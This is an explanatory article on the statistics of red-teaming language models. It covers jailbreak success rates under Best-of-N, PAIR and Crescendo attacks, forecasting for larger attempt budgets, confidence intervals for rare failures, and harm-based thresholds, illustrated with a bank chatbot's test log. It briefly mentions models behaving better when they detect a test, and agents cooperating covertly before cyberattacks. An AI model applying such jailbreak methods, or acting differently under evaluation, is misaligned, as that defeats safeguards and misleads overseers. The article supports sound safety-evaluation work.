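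*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, and keeps sending new versions until one draws a harmful reply. When successful versions were sent again, they worked only about 20% of the time. If every version had that chance, three successes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so the jailbreak would be nearly useless to an attacker who needs it to work repeatedly. It would still be quite good for an attacker who needs only one success, since at least one of ten attempts would work 89% of the time.

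*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a stricter rate, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if all *k* evaluations return a verdict of harmful. The paper tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. Raising *k* from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations compared. The rate for PAIR, an automated search method, fell from 96% to 80%.

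The experiment mostly measured the judge's consistency, not the jailbreaks' reliability. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same reply the same verdict each time. This is what we would expect if the ten evaluations judged the same reply instead of repeating the attack. For another attack, Crescendo, the ten-evaluation rate was 32% with the judge's temperature at 1 and 86% with it at zero. A team that uses a model judge should therefore set the judge's temperature to zero. To learn whether a jailbreak is reliable, the team has to send it again and judge the new replies.

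### Forecasting from few tries to many

Attackers may have far more tries than testers do. For numbers of tries up to those in the log, no forecasting is necessary. If a goal broke *c* times in *n* tries, the chance that a random selection of *K* of those tries includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* tries from *n*. For the bank's goal with two successes in ten, a selection of five tries includes at least one success 78% of the time. Averaged over all 40 goals, the share broken is 2.25% with one try, 5.7% with five and 7.5% with ten. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve like this instead of a single rate. It treats the order of the tries as irrelevant, so it suits repeated independent attempts better than campaigns.

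Predicting the attack success rate (ASR) for more tries than were logged requires a model of how the goals differ. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law, with −log(ASR) equal to *aN*^(−*b*) for *N* tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their attack succeeded on 41% of 159 goals within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. When they fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the result at 10,000, the average error for text attacks was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also describes a flaw in the data. Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a goal once the attack succeeded and drew tries in batches of 60, so the tries are not a simple independent sample and require a different statistical model.

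Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the variation between goals. They assume that each goal's success chance comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters to the number of successes on each goal. One parameter, *α*, describes how many goals have chances close to zero. If *n* tries per goal have broken a share ASR(*n*), the forecast for *N* tries is

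ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose 100 tries break 40% of goals and the fitted *α* is 0.3. Then 1,000 tries should break 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. A smaller *α* means that more goals are very hard and the success rate grows more slowly with additional tries.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 goals with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per goal, they predicted the result at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each goal's observed rate into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. If a goal has a 0.5% chance of success per try, all 100 tries will fail about 60% of the time, but at least one of 1,000 tries will almost certainly succeed.

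Even the better forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations. Biroli (2026) argues for a possible reason in *Escaping Alignment*: the exponent in the power law drifts upwards as the tries increase, so unbroken goals disappear faster than a straight extrapolation implies. A five-parameter model, fitted to no more than 100 altered versions of each request, predicted results for 10,000. However, Biroli tested it only on small open models, and mostly by adding noise to their internal representations of the request, which nobody can do through a chat window. For automated attacks like these, forecasting results for ten times as many tries as were measured seems reasonably safe, but the right curve for a hundred times as many is still in dispute.

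A bank that used Feng and colleagues' set-up would need 15,900 attempts. Cutting the number of goals to 40 raised the average error only to 2.9 points, but at 100 tries per goal that still requires 4,000 attempts, ten times as many as the bank's testers made. The testers succeeded on only three goals, so they have almost nothing to fit.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast a different quantity, the probability that the most dangerous of a large number of queries would draw a harmful output. For each query in a small sample, they measured the probability of the harmful output, even if it never appeared, and then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That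 is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not 2% from 10%.

Most of Jones and colleagues' measurements used the probabilities that a model assigns to particular words, which outside testers often can't see. In a smaller experiment using sampled replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would resemble the sample and that attackers wouldn't adapt. An expert running a campaign violates both assumptions, and none of these methods can predict what happens when someone thinks of a new kind of attack.

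### A rate with a stated definition

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, defines its figures for resistance to jailbreaks as the "chance of a break within one attempt". In late 2026 its benchmark for chemical weapons put that chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The figures for biological weapons were 2.9% and 6.2%.

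Under that definition, 1.4% doesn't describe the success rate of an attacker with 50 tries. If every goal were equally hard and the tries were independent, 50 tries would succeed on about half of the goals. If a few goals accounted for all the successful attacks, the rate could stay at 1.4%. We would need the results for each goal to tell which case applies.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions, in which an attempt is a single user message. The benchmark includes attacks that take several messages, so its attempts are presumably longer. It is therefore risky to compare Astra's 1.4% with the 0.3% break rate of GPT-6.1 Terra, the most robust model in the November competition, even though both are rates per attempt.

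The competition's success rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. For one group of 26 models, Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) achieved at least one break. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, a participant who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant made more than 1,200. Either most participants gave up early or a minority were much better at breaking the models, and probably both are true.

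### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. The underlying quantities must be ones that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. For a red-team log, that comes down to these conditions:

- Both tests use the same rule for success, and the judge's error rates are similar on both sets of replies.
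- Both use the same goals, or random samples from the same pool of goals.
- A try means the same thing in both, whether a message, a conversation or a campaign. Each goal gets the same number of tries, and the testers combine the results in the same way.
- The attackers have the same access, the same feedback and the same chance to tune their attacks on the goals that count towards the score.
- The difference is larger than chance alone would often produce.

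Two attacks that draw the same number of replies from the target may still take different amounts of effort. Nguyen and colleagues note that some attacks also use other models to write messages or score replies, and counting only the target's replies leaves out this work.

People often break the condition about goals when they compare kinds of harm within one report. If the bank's assistant fails on 5% of attempts about identity fraud and 1% of attempts about money laundering, the fraud requests may have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were sampled from what customers send, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure happens in use.

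Before-and-after comparisons need the same care. Suppose the bank's supplier updates a filter, and the testers resend their 400 old messages and get no successes. The fall from 2.25% to zero shows that the filter stops those messages. But the testers couldn't change their approach after each refusal in the replay, as they could in the original week. To find out whether the assistant has become harder to attack, they would have to run new campaigns on the same 40 goals, with ten attempts at each and the same freedom to adapt.

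## How much can a given number of attempts show?

Even if the bank's assistant didn't change, a second week of testing would probably not produce exactly nine successes. If each of 400 independent attempts has a 2.25% chance of success, the total will fall between 4 and 15 about 95% of the time, which corresponds to measured failure rates of 1% to nearly 4%. A failure rate therefore needs a range beside it, but researchers often leave it out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers include any statistics. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores.

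### Intervals for a failure rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual method, the normal approximation, assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve around the true one. With *k* failures in *n* attempts and an observed rate *p̂* = *k*/*n*, the interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

For the bank this gives 2.25% plus or minus 1.45 points, or 0.80% to 3.70%.

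The method is unreliable when failures are rare. After a test with no failures, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the system were certain never to fail. If a system fails 1% of the time and a team makes 100 attempts, the team has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and getting an interval that misses the true rate, although the interval should miss it only 5% of the time. With one, two or three failures in 400 attempts, the lower limit is below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate.

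In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025), the 95% interval included the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so most were not close to zero, and the method does worse when failures are rare, as they are in a robust product. They also found that the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the log, did poorly on small samples. It can't help when the log contains no failures, because every resample will contain none either.

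Two older methods work better. The Clopper–Pearson method uses exact probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which *k* or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson method keeps the bell curve but calculates its width from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed rate, so the interval doesn't collapse at zero. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

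(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| 95% interval | 0 of 520 | 4 of 328 | 9 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.03% to 2.41% | 0.80% to 3.70% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.73% | 0.48% to 3.09% | 1.19% to 4.22% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.71% | 0.33% to 3.09% | 1.03% to 4.23% |

The middle column shows a real case that Kaur analysed. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported in 2023 that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 0.3% or as high as about 3%.

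Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson, which tends to be wider than necessary. In these examples the two differ mainly at the lower limit. Their upper limits agree to within 0.02 points, so either method works for a team that wants to know how high the failure rate could be.

The same arithmetic applies to a jailbreak that works every time. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, notes that if all *N* independent trials agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 0.025^(1/*N*), which first exceeds one half at *N* = 6. Testers who want to show that a jailbreak works more often than not would therefore need six successes in six new tries.

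These intervals account only for chance, not for a judge's mistakes. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests directly on a model judge's scores, and shows a case where a judge in "substantial agreement" with people produced a false finding. Arawjo suggests using prediction-powered inference instead. The judge scores every reply, people label a random subset, and the average gap between the two on that subset is used to correct the judge's overall average. The resulting interval includes the uncertainty from both steps. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this method.

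### When nothing fails

In their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a simple way to interpret a study in which no patient had the adverse outcome. Their "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of that outcome at about three divided by the number of patients.

1. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
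2. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. These limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The 0.71% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there. Evaluators should state which kind they use.

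*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The rule is quite accurate even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

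If all 400 of the bank's attempts had been independent and had failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.75%. But if the testers had split them evenly among eight kinds of harm, each kind would have had only 50 attempts and an upper limit of about 6%. For a single goal with ten attempts, all refused, the upper limit would be 26% per attempt.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that a moderate number of samples per prompt is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour that testers could observe in practice. That may be true of common failures, but ten samples will usually miss a failure that occurs in 1% of responses.

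### Attempts that resemble each other

The calculations so far assume independent attempts, but testers often send many versions of the same request, and each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation within a cluster, *ρ*. It is 0 if the attempts in a cluster are no more alike than attempts from different clusters, and 1 if they always share the same result. Suppose a cluster contains *m* attempts and each result has variance *σ*². If the attempts were independent, the variance of their total would be *mσ*². Correlation adds *ρσ*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size:

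effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With 25 prompts per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

Real correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds an average of about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90, and allowing for it widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Jailbreak prompts made from a few templates are grouped in the same way, though neither of these examples is a safety test.

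The bank's log is also heavily clustered. Each of its 20 campaigns contained 20 attempts, and eight of the nine successes came from one campaign. The standard estimate, which compares the variation between campaigns with the variation within them, gives a *ρ* of about 0.32. The design effect is then about 7, so the 400 attempts provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. These figures are rough because only two campaigns had any successes.

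Kaur advises against putting 56 into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because that method requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect only corrects a variance. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the raw counts next to one from a model that accounts for the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the failure rate vary from cluster to cluster.

The Claude 2 results show why it matters whether failures are counted by prompt or by response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, but reported how many prompts had failed, so the interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to prompts. For one of the four failing prompts, the attack succeeded in about half of the samples. Users receive responses, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

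The right interval also depends on whether the team wants to describe the goals it tested or a wider population of similar goals. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes this distinction for benchmarks. Repeating the same 40 goals enough times would measure the assistant's average failure rate on those goals almost exactly, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty about other goals a fraudster might choose. In NIST's tests, some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

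Trying 400 goals once each would give a better estimate of the wider rate per attempt than trying 40 goals ten times each, if testers started afresh for each goal. But then the bank couldn't measure how many goals break within ten attempts.

NIST recommends considering mixed models, which separately estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a system answers the same question again. Models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but they answered each question more consistently in one task, and the questions were more alike in difficulty in the other. The same analysis of a red-team log would show whether testers should spend the next day on new goals or on more attempts at old ones. Mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages, so NIST advises evaluators to state those assumptions.

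### An adaptive campaign is one trial

Clustering is most extreme when an expert uses each reply to write the next message, so Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such messages as one trial. Counting each message as a trial would inflate the sample a hundredfold. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

By this standard the bank has two successes in 20 trials, a rate of 10% with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.2% to 32%. If every campaign had failed, the upper limit would have been 14% per campaign, compared with 0.75% per attempt if the team had treated all 400 attempts as independent. Even 20 may overstate the number of independent trials, because each tester ran five campaigns, probably remembered the earlier ones and may have compared notes with colleagues. If each tester's week counts as one trial, a week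 with no successes provides only four trials, and the upper limit is 53%.

Treating a campaign as one trial means setting *ρ* to 1 within it. This may be too strict for a tester who spends the day on unrelated ideas, and the estimate of 56 effective attempts is a compromise between 20 and 400. A strict count is safer when the log doesn't show how much each message depended on the previous one. However, it also makes a week without successful attacks look less informative than it is, because a skilled campaign can be a much harder test than a single prompt.

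### Bayesian intervals

Much recent statistical guidance favours Bayesian methods for small or clustered samples. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the model's failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, *k* successful attacks in *n* independent attempts give a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution. For the bank's nine successes, the interval is 1.2% to 4.2%, almost the same as Wilson's.

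The advantage is greater with clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions and found that, in small samples, intervals missed the true rate too often even with the usual adjustment for clustering. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The bank could use the same model, treating each campaign as a group.

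When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of prior, even among priors that statisticians call "noninformative". After 0 failures in 520 attempts, the uniform prior gives a one-sided upper limit of 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives about 0.37%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use real prior knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for medical scans caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, but an analyst who expected a risk close to the old agent's 0.15% could calculate a limit of 0.11% from the same data.

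Using an informative prior is reasonable for a drug with a well-understood predecessor. It is riskier for a language model, because a low failure rate on last year's version was measured against last year's attacks. A team that uses an informative prior should publish both the prior and the exact limit, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance came from the test rather than the prior.

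A team can also use Bayesian intervals to decide when to stop sampling. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling until the credible interval is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points at 97% probability. Across nine trial evaluations, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned samples and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

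An interval 5 points wide is too crude for rare failures. With a uniform prior, about 80 clean attempts would satisfy that rule, even though a system with a 1% failure rate would pass 80 attempts 45% of the time. Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, which would raise the requirement to about 420 attempts in this simple case. None of the nine evaluations triggered this safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. The method also assumes that the order of the samples doesn't matter, so it suits a fixed set of prompts better than a campaign.

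### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur's analysis starts from the decision that a team has to make. The question is how far a test with no failures should shift someone's belief from "this system is too risky" to "this system is acceptable". The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose an elevated failure rate, *p*ᵤ, and an acceptable one, *p*ₛ. Kaur sets *p*ₛ at half of *p*ᵤ because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%.
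2. Calculate the chance of *n* clean results at each rate. These are (1 − *p*ᵤ)^*n* and (1 − *p*ₛ)^*n*.
3. Divide the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio, Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is too risky by Λ gives the new odds.
4. Decide how small Λ has to be. If that threshold is *τ*, the test needs *n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)] prompts.

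If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, each clean result lowers the odds of an elevated rate by only about half a percent. Lowering the odds tenfold (*τ* = 0.1) takes 458 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is still half of it, it takes 46,049. Kaur calculates that, at the same ratio, even 100,000 clean results can't halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%.

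What a reader should conclude from a tenfold shift depends on their starting odds. Someone who began with even odds that the system is too risky would now put the chance at about 9%, while someone who began at four to one would still put it at 29%. Kaur sets the threshold from these starting odds and how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are even, the team needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

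Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a test with one failure. For a test of 520 prompts, this table shows how each result changes the odds, with the acceptable rate again set at half the elevated one.

| Elevated rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
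| 0.2% | 1.7 times towards acceptable | 1.2 times towards too risky |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards too risky |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.95 times towards too risky |

The two results carry equal weight at an elevated rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate the clean result is stronger, and below it the single failure is. At an elevated rate of 1%, a system should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is fewer than expected and counts in the system's favour. The single failure counts against the system but is weaker than the clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

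The comparison is also between two possible outcomes of one test, so it doesn't mean that passing a benchmark without failures offsets a failure found elsewhere. It concerns only the failure rate, not whether the system can fail at all.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 458 prompts depends heavily on comparing a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. In the table below, the elevated rate stays at 1% and only the acceptable rate changes.

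| Acceptable rate | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|
| 0% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 255 |
| 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.8% | 1,141 |

If the alternative is a model that never fails, about half as many prompts are enough. That comparison makes the test look more powerful, but no one seriously expects a deployed model never to fail. Before seeing the results, the team should choose an acceptable failure rate based on what the operator could tolerate.

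Comparing only two rates is a simplification, since the true rate could be 0.7% or 3%. A Bayesian analysis with a full prior avoids this, but its result depends on the prior. The confidence limit requires neither a choice of two rates nor a prior. If the true rate is 1%, a system has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts, which is the rule of three in reverse.

Kaur's formula uses the failure rate that the judge reports. Suppose the judge never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of real failures. Elevated and acceptable rates of 1% and 0.5% then appear as 0.6% and 0.3%, and a tenfold shift in the odds requires 765 clean prompts instead of 458. Clustering also raises the number, and a design effect of 3.4 would increase the original 458 to roughly 1,560.

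The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that two popular sets of test prompts look quite different from ordinary user messages, so a low failure rate on test prompts may not carry over to ordinary messages.

### Why a clean result needs a positive control

If the bank's testers had broken nothing all week, the assistant might have been robust, the testers might have been bad at breaking assistants, or a faulty script might have sent empty messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when a red team has limited access or resources.

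Kaur's formula can be extended to cover the testers' skill. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one campaign succeeds against a system that is too risky, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine (0.9/0.1). If the elevated rate were 0.1%, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. A few skilled campaigns can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of routine prompts, even though each campaign counts as a single trial.

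Now suppose the campaign breaks 90% of risky systems and 85% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five shift them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than one failure of the more selective campaign. If the campaign breaks 90% of both, its failure is not evidence either way, because it is just as likely to fail by chance against a risky system as against an acceptable one. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real attacks.

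How much a failed attack shows depends on how much more likely the attack is to fail against an acceptable system than against a risky one. An attack that breaks 99% of risky systems and 90% of acceptable ones is ten times as likely to fail against an acceptable system, so its failure can be informative despite its high success rate. The team has to know how often the attack fails against each kind of system.

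Testers can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, attacking a model known to be vulnerable with the same methods, time and judge as in the real test. The bank could put its system prompt on an older model with known jailbreaks and have the testers attack it without telling them which system is which. If they can't break the control, a clean result on the real assistant is very little evidence that it is robust. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

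A small control gives only a rough estimate of *q*₁. If ten campaigns against the vulnerable model produce nine successes, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 99.7%. If *q*₀ is 10%, one failed campaign against the real assistant could then shift the odds by a factor of anywhere from 2 to more than 300. A cautious team would use the factor of 2.

A control is more informative if its weakness is about as hard to find as the ones that worry the bank. Testing a model with no safeguards shows only that the testers can find obvious weaknesses. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires a system that the team already knows to be acceptable. If there isn't one, Kaur suggests using an upper bound for *q*₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. A clean result is also weaker evidence than the control suggests if the model detects the test and behaves better during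 it.

### Detecting a difference between two systems

If none of 299 prompts causes a failure, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate has halved takes far more attempts, because both the old and new rates are uncertain and the gap between them is small.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For two independent samples, the number of prompts needed for each system is about

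*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *z*₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and *z*₂ on the desired power. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm risk and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% then takes 3,679 prompts for each system, and a two-sided test takes 4,670. The squared difference in the denominator explains the size of these numbers, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

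In Kaur's simulations, a test with 400 prompts per system detected a halving of the failure rate only 19% of the time. So if the bank's supplier updates a filter and a second week of testing shows no significant improvement, the update may still have halved the failure rate. With 400 independent attempts before the update and 400 after, the rate would have to fall from 2.25% to roughly 0.3% for the bank to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

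Testing both systems on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts affect both systems equally. Suppose a new filter halves a 1% failure rate and introduces no new failures. The comparison depends only on prompts whose results change. If the filter made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be for better or worse, so five improvements and no deteriorations would happen about 3% of the time. About 1,350 prompts would give an 80% chance of seeing at least five improvements. In practice, random variation in the replies produces changes in both directions, so the reduction would be smaller. The method also works only with fixed prompts, so it can't replace new campaigns.

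Checking whether two systems' intervals overlap is an unreliable way to compare them. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap, which guards against false alarms but misses real differences. Suppose one assistant fails in 20 of 400 independent attempts and another in 8 of 400. Their Wilson intervals, 3.3% to 7.6% and 1.0% to 3.9%, overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.02. If the two assistants were equally robust, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time. Arawjo recommends calculating an interval for the difference itself, as do Bowyer and colleagues.

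## What failure rate is high enough to matter?

The bank's managers can't decide whether to keep the assistant online from the 2.25% failure rate alone. That rate would matter far more if each successful attack emptied someone's account than if it produced a rude poem. The managers also need to know how many people are likely to attack the assistant, how much effort a successful attack takes, and whether the attackers could have got the same help from a search engine.

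### From a failure rate to expected harm

If a chatbot receives 100,000 hostile attempts a day and fails in 0.1% of them, attackers succeed 100 times a day. How bad that is depends on what they get.

| What attackers get | Assumed harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rude text | One embarrassing screenshot | 100 screenshots a day |
| Help with a scam | An average loss of $50 | $5,000 a day |
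| Serious help with a weapon | A one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people | 0.1 deaths a day, or about 37 a year |

These harm figures are invented, and nobody knows the right figure for weapons. A developer could tolerate 100 rude replies a day indefinitely, but to get the expected deaths below one a year, it would have to cut the failure rate from 0.1% to less than 0.003%.

The number of attempts also depends on the harm, since far more people want to make a chatbot swear than want to build a weapon. If only ten attempts a day were about weapons, a failure rate of 0.1% would give one success every 100 days. The expected toll would fall from 37 deaths a year to about one every 270 years. Since each attack in this example kills 1,000 people, that equals about a 1-in-270,000 chance of an attack each year.

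In general,

expected added harm = *N* × *p* × *h* × *u*

where *N* is the number of hostile attempts, *p* is the success rate, *h* is the average harm per success, and *u* is the share of that harm that the attackers couldn't have caused without the system. The table assumes that *u* is 1.

The bank could use the same formula to set a maximum failure rate. Suppose it expects 200 hostile attempts a day, and one success in ten leads to a fraud that costs $2,000, so *h* is $200. At a failure rate of 2.25%, it would lose about $900 a day. If it is willing to lose $200 a day, the maximum rate is 200 / (200 × 200), or 0.5%. The assistant's rate is well above that. Even 400 clean attempts would not have shown that the rate was within 0.5%, because the upper limit would still have been 0.75%.

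The inputs also affect each other. *N* goes up when a jailbreak spreads online and down when the system gets harder to break, and *p* depends on which attacks the testers chose, while real fraudsters may choose others. The result is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows where more work would help. If the bank's estimate of *h* could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, it has little reason to spend another week finding out whether *p* is 1% or 4%.

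### Competing standards

The strictest standard counts any reproducible attack as a failure of the system. This makes sense for requests where a single answer could do enormous damage. It is unworkable as a general rule because almost any system will fail if testers try for long enough, so the verdict would depend mainly on how long they tried. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, uses a narrower version called the Minimal Standard, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Under this standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because the set of attacks is fixed, two teams testing the same model can get the same verdict.

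Another approach is to set a limit on the failure rate, as in the bank's calculation. Ofcom recommends choosing a limit but doesn't supply one, and developers' safety frameworks don't reliably supply one either, so a small team will usually have to work out its own. The frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which determine when a model needs safeguards but not how often those safeguards may fail. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, a developer adds safeguards once a model is capable enough to enable serious harm without them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The US government has a framework for evaluating frontier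 models, but the White House chose not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

The limit should apply to the failure rate itself and not only to how much that rate changes under attack, a difference MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap". A system that gives unsafe replies to 30% of plain requests and 31% of disguised ones has a gap of only one percentage point, but nobody should deploy it.

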